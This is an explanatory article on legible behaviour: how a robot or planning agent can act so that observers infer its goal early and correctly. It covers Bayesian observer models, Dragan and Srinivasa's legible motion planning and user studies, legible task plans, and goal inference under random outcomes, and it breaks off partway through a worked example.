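# Legible behaviour: how an agent's actions reveal its goal when outcomes are uncertain

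## What it means for behaviour to be legible

Behaviour is legible when someone watching an agent can tell, early and correctly, what the agent is trying to achieve. Researchers in robotics and automated planning study legibility because people who work beside a machine often have to guess its goal from its movements alone.

An efficient agent can still mislead people about its goal. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022) show this in *Guess what I'm doing* with a maze that has two marked places, A and B, and a robot heading for B. One shortest route to B runs through A, while another, just as short, keeps away from A. A bystander who sees the robot set off along the first route may well think it is going to A. On the second route, the robot moves away from A as soon as it can, so the bystander has little reason to make that mistake. A planning algorithm that minimises only the length of the trip may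 return either route.

In this maze, the agent can make its goal clear without losing efficiency, which is unusual. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) reports that legible plans generated for several standard planning problems were generally less efficient. The problems also differed in how much clearer a plan could become.

### The parts of the definition

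Legibility involves an agent with a true goal θ*, an observer, a set of goals that the observer considers possible (each written θ), and the behaviour she has seen so far. Behaviour is legible to the extent that the observer, having seen only the beginning, already puts most of her confidence in θ*.

Legibility therefore depends on the possible goals and the observer as well as the agent. If A were not a possible goal, the two routes through the maze would be equally legible, because an observer could not confuse B with anything else. The observer's viewpoint mattered in an earlier experiment that Faria and colleagues recall, in which their robot served water to groups of three people who did not know the order of serving. When the robot moved as efficiently as possible, people were sometimes unsure whose turn it was and got in one another's way. Legible movements worked better but still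 confused some participants, because from their angle the robot seemed to be reaching for somebody else.

To act legibly, an agent needs an observer model, which is an assumption about how the observer forms beliefs about the agent's goal from its behaviour. Persiani and Hellström describe this as a second-order theory of mind (reasoning about what someone else thinks about oneself). In their account, the robot plans so that the observer will correctly infer its goal.

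Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the correct goal "quickly and confidently", where confidence is the probability she assigns to the goal she infers. Without the speed requirement, nearly all behaviour would count as legible, because the final state often reveals the goal, as Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explicability?*. (It may not when an agent can achieve several of the goals at once.) The correctness requirement rules out the route through A, which quickly makes the bystander confident in a false belief that she may act on.

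Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, give the example of a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk where a pedestrian is waiting. The car could save time by keeping its speed and braking late. It would stop either way, but the pedestrian needs to know that before she steps out, and she can see it in time if the car starts slowing down further away.

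### Legible, predictable, explicable

Dragan and Srinivasa argue that legibility and predictability are different properties of motion, although people tend to assume that a robot which moves as expected will also make its intentions clear. Legibility concerns the inference from action to goal, as when an observer sees someone pouring beans into a grinder and concludes that she wants coffee. Predictability concerns the opposite inference. In their definition, motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, such as pouring beans into the grinder when the goal is coffee.

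Legible and predictable behaviour differ when more than one goal could explain what the agent has done so far. If a robot hand reaches straight for a green object with a red one close by, its motion is predictable, but for much of the way it could be reaching for either object. If the hand first swings out, away from the red object, its goal becomes clear early, but someone who knew the goal would not have expected that path. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting, from which the word "legibility" comes. We take care to write clearly when others have to read our writing, but our friends would be surprised to find such careful handwriting in our diaries.

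In the two-route maze, the routes are equally predictable, but only one is legible. A bystander who knew that the robot was going to B would have no more reason to expect one route than the other.

Explicability is the degree to which behaviour fits what the observer expects of an agent with some purpose. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) illustrates it with a robot whose arm sticks out. The robot takes a longer route to its destination because its arm might hit a wall on the direct path. An observer who does not know about the arm expects the robot to go straight there and finds the detour baffling, despite knowing the destination.

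Definitions of explicability vary more than definitions of legibility. Early work took the goal as known and measured how far a plan was from the plans the observer expected. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) instead gives the observer one extra hypothesis, that none of her ideas about the agent is right and it might as well be acting at random. Under this definition, behaviour is explicable to the extent that this hypothesis stays improbable.

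Under that hypothesis, legibility and explicability can conflict. In an example from the same paper, a robot is fetching coffee in an office, but the floor manager thinks it might be collecting mail instead. The robot cannot move upwards on the floor plan, so it can show that it isn't collecting mail by taking a path from which it can't reach the mail. If coffee and mail are the only possible goals, that path makes the robot's goal as clear as possible, though it looks odd. A manager who is less sure that these are the only possible goals may wonder whether the robot is going to empty the trash or has broken down. This second manager seems more realistic, and the example suggests that a judgment that behaviour is legible is only as reliable as the list of goals it assumes.

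A robot could also tell people what it is doing. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* treats explanation as an alternative to changing the behaviour. The robot with the protruding arm still takes its detour but tells the observer about the arm, correcting her understanding of the robot so that the detour makes sense. *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), a review, treats legibility and explainability as similar because both reduce doubt about an agent's goals. They do so at different times and by different means. Faria and colleagues contrast an agent that justifies a decision afterwards with one whose purpose is clear while it is still deciding and acting. An explanation in words also requires a shared vocabulary, whereas legible behaviour requires only that the observer can watch.

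Researchers use "legibility" in different senses. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) uses it to mean how correctly people interpret the explicit messages a robot gives before it acts. In work on legible decision-making, it refers to intention shown through the actions themselves. How easily people can follow an AI system's written reasoning is a separate subject.

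### The tools, on a grid of four cells

This example simplifies the maze to a two-by-two grid. The robot starts at the bottom left, A is at the bottom right and B is at the top right. The robot can reach B by going right to A and then up, or by going up and then right. Each attempt to move costs 1. With probability 0.15 the attempt fails and the robot stays where it is, the same failure rule that Faria and colleagues use in their maze experiments.

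This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The states are the four cells, the actions are the moves, and the reward is −1 for each attempt until the robot reaches its goal. Many MDPs also have a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. In the grid, γ is 1, so nothing is discounted. The two goals give two MDPs, which differ only in where the trip ends.

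A policy is a rule that says which action, or which mix of actions, the agent takes in each state. To compare actions one uses the Q-value, the expected total reward of taking an action in a state and acting optimally for a given goal afterwards:

Q(s, a | θ) = r(s, a | θ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′ | θ)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, r is the immediate reward, and V(s′ | θ) is the best expected total from s′ onwards. A successful step takes 1/0.85, or about 1.18, attempts on average. At the start the Q-values are:

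| First move | If the goal is A | If the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | −1.18 | −2.35 |
| Up | −3.18 | −2.35 |

The value −3.18 is the sum of −1 for the attempt to go up and the expected value of the cell where the robot ends up. With probability 0.85 the robot reaches the top left cell, which is two steps from A and has a value of −2.35. With probability 0.15 it stays at the start, which is one step from A and has a value of −1.18.

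The two moves are equally good for a robot bound for B, but going up is a clear waste for a robot bound for A. An observer can use that difference to infer the goal. Her belief b is a probability distribution over the possible goals. Suppose she starts with b(A) = b(B) = 0.5, and expects a robot bound for A to choose right nine times in ten and up once in ten, and a robot bound for B to choose each move half the time. When she sees the robot choose action a in state s, she uses Bayes' rule to update her belief. She multiplies her old belief in each goal by the probability of that action under that goal, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

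new b(θ) = P(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ P(a | s, θ′) b(θ′)

The sum in the denominator covers every possible goal θ′. If the robot chooses up, the products are 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B, and her belief in B rises to 0.83. If it chooses right, the products are 0.45 and 0.25, and her belief in B drops to 0.36. A robot that goes right and then continues past A will correct her belief, but only after half the trip is over.

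The "nine times in ten" was an assumption. Researchers usually derive such expectations from the Q-values, with a formula that makes better actions exponentially more likely.

### Why an observer can read goals from actions at all

Any single action is compatible with many goals. A robot that steps right might want to reach A, visit every cell, or drain its battery. Csibra and Gergely, in *Obsessed with goals*, call inferring a goal from an action an inverse problem, which an observer can solve only with further assumptions. They hold that inferring an action from a goal requires such assumptions just as much.

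The main assumption in most models of legibility is the principle of rational action. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) states that a goal explains an action if and only if the observer sees the action as the most justifiable one available towards that goal, given the physical constraints. Put more loosely, agents pursue their goals efficiently. The observer of the four-cell grid relied on this principle when she thought that a robot whose goal was A was unlikely to go up.

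Some of the evidence that people reason this way comes from infants. In an experiment described in the 1998 paper, infants repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. The infants looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it moved in a straight line, which they had never seen it do. Psychologists interpret longer looking as a sign of surprise, which would mean the infants expected an efficient approach rather than a familiar movement. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, propose that one-year-olds do this without attributing mental states to anyone, by directly relating the action, the end state and the constraints of the situation.

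If observers infer goals by assuming efficiency, as the principle holds, an agent that departs from the efficient path to make its goal clear undermines that assumption. Some evidence supports this worry. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, reports that inefficient action may keep infants of 7 to 12 months from seeing an action as directed at a goal at all. In tests with adults, Dragan and Srinivasa found that some departure from the expected path was often necessary to convey intent, but that too much confused people and lowered their confidence. A detour can still reveal a goal because observers compare goals. When the robot hand swings away from the red object, the swing is a little inefficient as a reach for the green object and much more inefficient as a reach for the red one. A detour can therefore indicate a goal as long as it would be even less efficient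 for the rival goals and the observer does not rule out all of them.

Uncertain outcomes make legible behaviour harder because the principle of rational action concerns what an agent chooses, while an observer often sees only what happens. For this reason, Faria and colleagues have the robot stay put after a failed move, which gives no misleading sign of its goal. In Miura and Zilberstein's maze, an accident can look like a choice because the agent may veer to the left or right of its intended direction, each with probability 0.15. Suppose that in the four-cell grid an attempt to go up carried the robot right with probability 0.15, and an attempt to go right carried it up just as often. An observer who had the same expectations as before about the robot's choices, but saw only where it ended up, would raise her belief in B to 0.69 after an upward move, instead of 0.83. The robot might also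 choose up and land on A. Unlike a robot arm with reliable motors, it cannot settle on one clear path in advance. It needs a policy that covers every cell it might land in, and what the observer believes by the time it gets there depends partly on luck.

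## Legibility of robot paths and task plans with certain outcomes

A robot arm with reliable motors goes where its planner sends it, so the planner can choose the whole path in advance and compute what an observer would believe at every point along it. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined legibility mathematically for this case, and other researchers later extended the definition to plans made up of separate actions.

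Their definition turns the two opposite inferences described earlier, from goal to action and from action to goal, into formulas. A path is more legible if an observer can infer the right goal after seeing less of the path.

### From the cost of a path to a belief about the goal

Both inferences use a cost function C, which assigns a number to every path. The lower the number, the more efficient the path looks to the observer. C might be the length of the path, or it might also penalise passing close to obstacles. It describes what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimise, and she may be wrong.

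She expects the cheapest path, but a slightly different one shouldn't astonish her. Dragan and colleagues therefore let the probability of a path ξ fall exponentially as its cost rises:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C[ξ])

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Nothing more is needed to infer the action from the goal. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost C[ξ], and exp(−C[ξ]) scores a path's predictability between 0 and 1.

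The inference from action to goal takes a few more steps, which Dragan and Srinivasa set out in their 2014 article. Suppose the robot started at S and is now at Q, and call the part of the path the observer has seen ξ(S→Q). Bayes' rule gives her belief in each goal θ:

b(θ) ∝ P(ξ(S→Q) | θ) b₀(θ)

Here b₀ is her belief before the robot moved, and P(ξ(S→Q) | θ) is the probability that a robot bound for θ would begin in this way. To find that probability, take all the paths from S to θ, weight each by exp(−C), and ask what share of the total weight belongs to paths that begin with ξ(S→Q). Costs add up along a path, so all the paths in that share have the factor exp(−C[ξ(S→Q)]) in common:

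P(ξ(S→Q) | θ) = exp(−C[ξ(S→Q)]) × W(Q, θ) / W(S, θ)

W(Q, θ) is the total weight of all paths from Q to θ, and W(S, θ) is the same for paths from S. There are infinitely many such paths, so these totals are integrals and are hard to compute. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each of them by a constant times the weight of the cheapest path, a shortcut known as Laplace's method. If D(q, θ) is the cost of the cheapest path from q to θ, then

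P(ξ(S→Q) | θ) ≈ k exp(−C[ξ(S→Q)] − D(Q, θ)) / exp(−D(S, θ))

where k is the same for every goal. The formula compares two trips to θ: the cheapest one that includes what the robot has already done, and the cheapest one from the start. A goal is plausible if the robot has wasted little on the way to it.

One more simplification is possible. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels when the observer rescales her beliefs to sum to 1. This leaves

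b(θ) ∝ exp(D(S, θ) − D(Q, θ)) b₀(θ)

The difference D(S, θ) − D(Q, θ) is the progress the robot has made towards θ. The observer in this model considers only this progress, so she would believe the same thing if the robot had driven in circles before reaching Q. This is an odd way to model a person, and it causes problems later.

The formula also has no rationality parameter β, because the choice of cost units has the same effect. If all costs double, the observer reacts more strongly to each wasted step, as she would with a higher β.

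### A worked example

A robot starts at (0, 0) and is going to (−3, 4). An observer thinks (−3, 4) and (3, 4) are equally likely goals. Both are 5 units from the start. The cost function is the length of the path, which keeps the arithmetic simple, although Laplace's method suits costs that are roughly quadratic and length isn't.

If the robot goes straight to its goal, it is at (−1.2, 1.6) after 2 units. It is then 3 units from the true goal and 4.84 from the other, so it has made 2 units of progress towards the true goal and 0.16 towards the other. The observer therefore gives the true goal a probability of e² / (e² + e^0.16), or about 0.86.

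Suppose the robot instead first moves 2 units sideways to (−2, 0). The true goal is now 4.12 units away and the other 6.40. The robot is only 0.88 units closer to its goal, but it is 1.40 units farther from the other, so the observer's belief in the true goal rises to about 0.91. But the whole path is now about 6.1 units long instead of 5.

| Distance travelled | Belief in the true goal, direct path | Belief in the true goal, sideways first |
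|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The sideways path is ahead at first, but by the third unit the direct path has caught up. Which of them is more legible overall depends on how much the early beliefs count. Dragan and colleagues' score is a weighted average of the belief in the true goal over the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ b(θ*, t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

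Here b(θ*, t) is the belief in the true goal at time t and f(t) is the weight. They suggest, for example, f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so that the weight falls steadily to zero at arrival. With this weight and constant speed, the direct path scores about 0.77 and the sideways path about 0.83. The sideways path's extra length doesn't lower its score, because dividing by the total weight removes the effect of duration.

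### How a planner finds a legible path

The score can rank existing paths. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, find new ones using gradient ascent, which improves a path in many small steps. Their program starts with the most predictable path, stored as a list of points. At each step it calculates which direction to shift every point to raise the score fastest, and moves the points slightly that way. It also spreads each shift along the rest of the path to keep the movement smooth.

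In the worked example, the path will bend sideways, away from the other goal. Near the start, belief in the true goal rises with the difference between the robot's progress towards that goal and its progress towards the other one. A short step straight at the true goal also brings the robot closer to the other goal, by 0.28 of the step's length, so the difference is only 0.72. A step directly sideways brings the robot 0.6 of the step's length closer to the true goal and takes it 0.6 further from the other, a difference of 1.2. No other direction gives a larger difference, because any upward movement at the start brings the robot closer to both goals equally.

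Animators call this kind of movement exaggeration and consider it a basic principle of animation. Dragan and Srinivasa's program produced it by maximising the score, without any explicit rule for exaggeration.

How much exaggeration a path needs depends on the scene. If the two objects are close together, the direct path is more ambiguous and the hand has to swing out further. Short distances also make the goal harder to infer. If the worked example is shrunk to half its size, an observer who has seen the same fraction of the direct path has a belief of only 0.71 in the correct goal, because the path so far would be only a small detour if the robot were heading for the other one. When the target is the middle of three objects in a row, the straight path is the most legible, since a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour. In a scene with an obstacle, the most legible path may pass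 closer to the obstacle than expected if this helps the observer tell the goals apart.

The method does not guarantee the best path, because gradient ascent can stop at a path that no small change improves, even when a very different path would score higher. Dragan and Srinivasa found that different starting paths sometimes led to different results.

### Why exaggeration needs a limit

The score doesn't limit how far the robot exaggerates. In the worked example, the belief in the true goal keeps rising for as long as the robot moves left. If the robot went 10 units to the left before turning towards its goal, the belief would reach 0.996 by the time it turned, but the trip would be 18 units long instead of 5. The problem is even worse with Dragan and Srinivasa's own cost function, which adds up squared velocities. They prove that with two goals a path can become arbitrarily unpredictable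 while its score keeps improving.

Real people would have stopped believing in either goal long before that. They might decide that the robot had broken down or was going somewhere else. The observer in the model can't reach either conclusion, because she has to divide all her confidence between the goals on the list and ignores how much effort the robot has already wasted.

Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to cap the cost of the path, C[ξ] ≤ c. They call the set of paths under the cap a trust region because they trust the model of the observer only there. If a search step would push the path over the cap, the program removes the part of the step that raises the cost and keeps the rest. In the worked example, a length cap of 5.5 would let the robot go sideways for about 1.05 units before it had to head for its goal. The belief at that point would be about 0.78.

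The cap keeps the robot away from situations in which the model fails but, as they acknowledge, doesn't correct the model. Using a cap also leaves open how high it should be, which they tried to settle by experiment.

### What the user studies found

The first of two studies in Dragan and Srinivasa's 2014 article tested whether the two scores agreed with people's judgments. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a reach toward one of two objects placed close together. The reacher was a moving dot, a two-armed robot named HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out so that the eyes could not reveal the target. Each performed one reach that scored better on predictability and one that scored better on legibility.

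Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched a video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. They rated the predictable reaches 0.8 points higher on average than the legible ones. Other participants didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier they gave it. Legible reaches averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

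Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the type of reach accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in each. The advantage of legible reaches was also weaker for the human than for the dot and the robot. People guessed the human's goal correctly but took longer to commit to an answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that we have such firm expectations of how humans move that even a slight oddity makes us hesitate.

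The result for HERB fits the theory less well, because people found its legible reach at least as predictable as the reach meant to be predictable. To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five other people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another thought HERB would move one joint at a time. A third expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

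This is a problem for legibility as well as predictability, because the observer infers the goal using the same cost function. If people disagree about what is efficient for a robot, no single C will describe them all. Dragan and Srinivasa propose learning C from movements that the observer demonstrates, or letting people get used to the robot until they share its C. In their early results, the second approach helped when the robot's movements were fairly natural, but much less when they weren't.

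The second study used the moving dot again, where the researchers had a better idea of what people expected. It compared the most predictable path with the most legible paths under cost caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each participant watched one path in a video slowed to 28 seconds and stopped it when they recognised the goal. Of 320 people, 297 gave usable answers.

The cap accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation, a much bigger effect than the type of reach had in the first study. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one. Average legibility was highest at a cap of 40. It didn't fall significantly at high caps, even at 320, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to.

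Looking at individual answers, they found that people who watched the most exaggerated path tended either to answer almost at once or to wait until the end. These people seemed to learn little from the middle of the movement, which a measure that relies on people choosing when to answer can easily miss. So they showed 90 more people only the first half of a path and asked for the goal, a confidence rating and how strongly they believed that the dot was heading for neither object. Confidence, counting wrong answers as negative, was higher at 40 than at either the predictable extreme or 320. (The printed p-value of 0.45 for the comparison between 40 and 320 does not fit the test statistic of 2.43 and is presumably a misprint.) The belief that the dot was heading for neither object was also clearly stronger at 320 than at 40.

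These results support a trust region, though perhaps not quite the one Dragan and Srinivasa had in mind. In the main experiment, people still guessed early and correctly when the motion was exaggerated too much, but they were less sure halfway through of what they were seeing. That matters more if they have to keep working next to the robot than if they only have to name its goal once. The figure of 40 also comes from one scene with one dot and one cost function. A designer would need a new experiment, or a way to estimate how ambiguous the scene is, to choose a cap for anything else.

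In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested whether legible motion helps people who are working with a robot on a physical task, which the videos couldn't show. Her results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved task performance and made the collaboration more fluent, and that people reported more trust and comfort.

### Recognising the goal of a plan

Many robot tasks, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels, are sequences of separate actions rather than paths through space. An observer may need to know which stack the robot is building, not where its hand is going. The definition of legibility also applies to these task plans if we can compute D, the minimum cost of reaching each goal. D is just a distance for a dot moving on a plane, and a planner can compute it for a task plan.

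A classical planner is a program that takes a description of the present situation, the available actions and a goal, and searches for an efficient sequence of actions that achieves the goal. It plans as if every action will work. Ramírez and Geffner (2011) describe how such planners can also recognise goals, by turning the problem of explaining somebody's actions into one of generating plans.

In the cost-based form of this idea, the planner looks for two plans for each possible goal: the cheapest one that includes the observed actions, and the cheapest one that does not. Call the difference between their costs Δ(θ). The probability of the observed actions O, if the agent's goal is θ, is then

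P(O | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(θ)))

If the observed actions are part of a good plan for θ, Δ is zero or negative and the probability is a half or more. If they are a detour, Δ is positive and the probability drops, more steeply when β is higher. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a belief about the goal, as before.

The four-cell grid gives a small example, if its moves never fail. The robot starts at the bottom left, with A to its right and B at the top right, and an observer sees it move up. The shortest plan for A that includes this move takes three steps and the shortest without it takes one, so Δ(A) = 2. For B, both plans take two steps, so Δ(B) = 0. With β = 1, the probability of the move is 0.12 if the goal is A and 0.5 if the goal is B. An observer who began with equal beliefs would put 0.81 on B. This is close to the 0.83 she reached earlier, when her expectations were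 assumed rather than calculated from plan lengths.

Dragan and colleagues' formula also depends on a cost difference, but it compares the agent's behaviour with the lowest-cost path of all, whereas the formula here compares it with the lowest-cost plan that avoids the observed actions. Ramírez and Geffner's 2011 paper extends goal recognition to the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which actions have random outcomes and the acting agent has to plan from its belief about a state it can't see.

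### Choosing actions that give the goal away

In goal recognition, an observer infers an agent's goal from its actions. To be legible, the agent still has to find actions from which such an observer would infer the right goal.

In transparent planning, the agent's task is to communicate its goal through its actions, which it chooses one at a time. Each state in its planning problem combines a state of the world with a goal that the observer might attribute to the agent. Each action's effect on the world is certain, but its effect on what the observer believes is only probable. To get the probabilities, the agent runs a goal recognition program, called an "observer stereotype", that stands in for the observer. Running it for every action under consideration is slow, so the approach uses a faster approximation of the standard method. In tests on a range of planning problems with three stereotypes,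 these agents conveyed their goals sooner than agents that simply pursued them. Persiani and Hellström regard transparent planning as legible planning under another name.

A method from 2021 was designed to work without a special planner. It works on any problem written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format that many existing planners can read.

Their observer judges how rational the observed actions π would be for each goal, by dividing one plan cost by another:

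R(π, θ) = cost of the cheapest plan for θ / cost of the cheapest plan for θ that includes π

R is 1 if the observed actions fit into an optimal plan and gets closer to 0 the more they waste. To make an ordinary planner include the observed actions, Persiani and Hellström rewrite the problem. Each observed action switches on a marker, but only if the marker for the previous one is already on, and the goal now requires the last marker. The planner can't reach the goal without performing the observed actions in the right order. The probability of the actions under each goal is then proportional to exp(R/τ), where a small τ makes the observer more sensitive to waste. (1/τ plays the part of β.)

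Dividing costs instead of subtracting them can change which behaviour counts as legible. In the worked example, with two equally likely goals, the observer's belief depends only on the gap between the two values of R. After one unit of travel, the gap is 0.14 on the direct path and 0.16 on the sideways path, so the sideways path is still more legible. After two units, the gaps are 0.27 and 0.22, so the direct path is now more legible. For Dragan and colleagues' observer, the sideways path is more legible at both points. The results differ because the cost of the path so far no longer cancels when costs are divided. A long detour makes the behaviour look less rational for every goal, including the true one, so the ratio limits some of the exaggeration that Dragan and Srinivasa had to rule out with a cap.

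Persiani and Hellström score a plan by comparing the observer's belief after each action with complete certainty about the true goal, then averaging the results over all the actions. Their definition allows extra weight for early actions, but they weighted every action equally in their tests. As tested, their measure therefore puts less emphasis on revealing the goal early than a score that gives later actions less weight.

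Finding the most legible plan would in principle require searching all plans. An action that makes the goal less clear may be followed by one that makes it much clearer, so the search can't safely discard a plan for starting badly. Persiani and Hellström instead use a diverse planner, which produces many different plans for the same goal by repeatedly forbidding the ones it has already found. They generate up to 200 plans for the true goal and choose the one with the highest value of legibility minus γ times cost, where γ is a penalty on long plans, not a discount factor. This method can miss a better plan that the planner didn't generate.

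The agent doesn't have to assume that the observer knows everything it knows. In one example, a scout robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows it on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that are not on the commander's map, so it uses the commander's map to calculate how legible a plan is and its own map to calculate the plan's cost. The plan it selects crosses some of the obstacles, which raises its cost, but avoids the other rooms that the commander might think the robot is heading for.

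### How much legibility costs in standard planning problems

Persiani and Hellström tested their method in nine domains (families of planning problems), with ten problems per domain and four possible goals per problem. The table shows the chosen plan's legibility and length, each divided by the optimal plan's, when the planner generated 200 plans and the observer saw every action.

| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
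|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks-world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

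The gain in legibility from a longer plan varies widely between domains. On the campus problems, plans that were 10 per cent longer were 32 per cent more legible, while on the grid problems, plans had to be 35 per cent longer for a gain of 3 per cent. Persiani and Hellström write that it was always possible to gain legibility by making plans longer. This is true of their averages over all domains, but not of intrusion detection, where the method found no plan more legible than the optimal one when the observer saw everything.

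The plans in blocks-world and logistics are enormous because some loops of actions in these domains can raise the legibility score without limit, so the agent does best by repeating them. Dividing costs evidently doesn't prevent every kind of exaggeration. With no penalty, searching 200 plans instead of 50 raised the average legibility from 1.31 to 1.54, but it also raised the average length from 1.36 to 2.09 times the optimum.

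A penalty on length helps, but no single value suits every domain. At γ = 0.01, the campus plans kept most of their advantage, while the blocks-world plans were still two and a half times as long as necessary. At γ = 0.1, almost all the excess length disappeared, but so did nearly all the gain in legibility. It isn't very surprising that the domains differ, since the penalty applies to every action, and an optimal plan has about 5 actions on campus and 31 in logistics. Users would have to tune γ for each kind of task, much as Dragan and Srinivasa had to find their cap by experiment.

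A more basic problem with these figures is that no people took part in the tests, so "more legible" means only that the observer model came closer to certainty about the true goal. Persiani and Hellström leave the question of whether human observers would agree to future work. Dragan and Srinivasa's studies suggest that they might not when a plan is several times longer than necessary. A person who watches a robot stack and unstack the same blocks may well conclude that it has no goal.

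Like Dragan and Srinivasa's method for paths, this method chooses a complete plan before the agent starts, so it depends on every action working as intended.

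## Inferring a goal when actions have random outcomes

The formula for robot paths treats the robot's position as evidence of what the robot chose. If a gust of wind pushes a delivery drone two metres to the left, the formula counts the push as progress towards whatever lies on the left. The observer then changes her mind about the drone's goal, although the drone did not choose to move left.

The formula also needs the cost of the best path from the current position to each goal. When actions can fail, the agent has no single best path, only a policy with an expected cost. Finally, every path in the formula ends at a goal, but a robot that keeps a warehouse tidy never finishes its task. The observer may also want to infer something other than a destination. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's driving problems, she wants to know whether a car is aware of a pedestrian.

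Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, noted that earlier research on legibility covered only deterministic settings, which exclude tasks such as driving. To handle random outcomes, they borrowed a model of how people understand one another's actions.

### From paths to policies

Goal recognition offers one way to deal with chance. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) considers tasks in which an action can have several outcomes, and replaces plans with policies. The probability of the observations O under a goal is then an average over the policies that an agent with that goal might follow:

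P(O | θ) = Σ P(O | π) P(π | θ)

The sum runs over policies π. A related paper, *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2021), works through a case with three possible goals. After two observations, their probabilities are 0.524, 0.475 and 0.001. The program picks the most probable goal, which is correct, so the case counts as a success. For legibility this would be a poor result, because the observer is still almost undecided between two goals. Finding a policy for each goal takes most of the computing time, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of goals.

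In an MDP, the observer can update her belief after every step instead of comparing whole policies. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do something like this. An observer imagines how an agent would plan for each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the actions she sees. The agent she imagines follows a softmax policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its Q-value:

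π(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a | θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′ | θ))

Here the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. Miura and Zilberstein combine this policy with the transition probabilities of the MDP. When the observer sees the agent take action a in state s and end up in s′, her new belief is

new b(θ) ∝ P(s′ | s, a, θ) × π(a | s, θ) × b(θ)

They call this the BST update, after the initials of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum.

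If actions work the same way whatever the agent's goal, the factor P(s′ | s, a, θ) is equal for every goal and cancels. An observer who saw the drone steer straight ahead learns nothing more about its goal from the gust that carried it left. The factor matters when the hidden type is a physical property, such as the condition of a robot's gripper. Suppose a robot drops one block in three if its gripper is worn and one in ten if it is sound. An observer who thought both conditions equally likely would, after seeing one drop, assign probability 0.77 to a worn gripper, even though she saw what the robot was trying to do.

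The path formula is closely related to this update. Suppose actions never fail, β is 1, and the Q-values use a smoothed maximum (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials) instead of the value of the best action. Multiplying the softmax probabilities along a path then gives exactly the ratio of path weights that Dragan and colleagues started from and then approximated using optimal paths.

### How rational the observer expects the agent to be

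The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the observer expects the agent to choose its best action. At β = 0, she expects it to choose uniformly at random whatever its goal, so its actions don't change her belief about the goal. As β approaches infinity, she expects it to choose only the best action, or each of the best actions with equal probability if several tie.

In the four-cell grid, a robot heading for A under the softmax policy with β = 1 moves right first with probability 0.88, close to the "nine times in ten" assumed there.

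A suitable value of β depends on the units of reward, just as the path formula's sensitivity to waste depended on the units of cost. Miura and Zilberstein use β = 1 in most of their problems but 0.25 in the driving problems, where a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and the Q-values are therefore much further apart.

Researchers also differ over which Q-values to use. Miura and Zilberstein assume that the agent will act optimally after the present step. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) describes a version in which the agent keeps following the same imperfect policy, so each Q-value already includes the effect of the agent's later mistakes.

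A small example shows how the update works. An agent can go left, straight or right, and the observer thinks that goals A and B are equally likely. A is ahead and somewhat to the left, B ahead and somewhat to the right. With β = 1:

| Action | Q-value for A | Q-value for B | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | New belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
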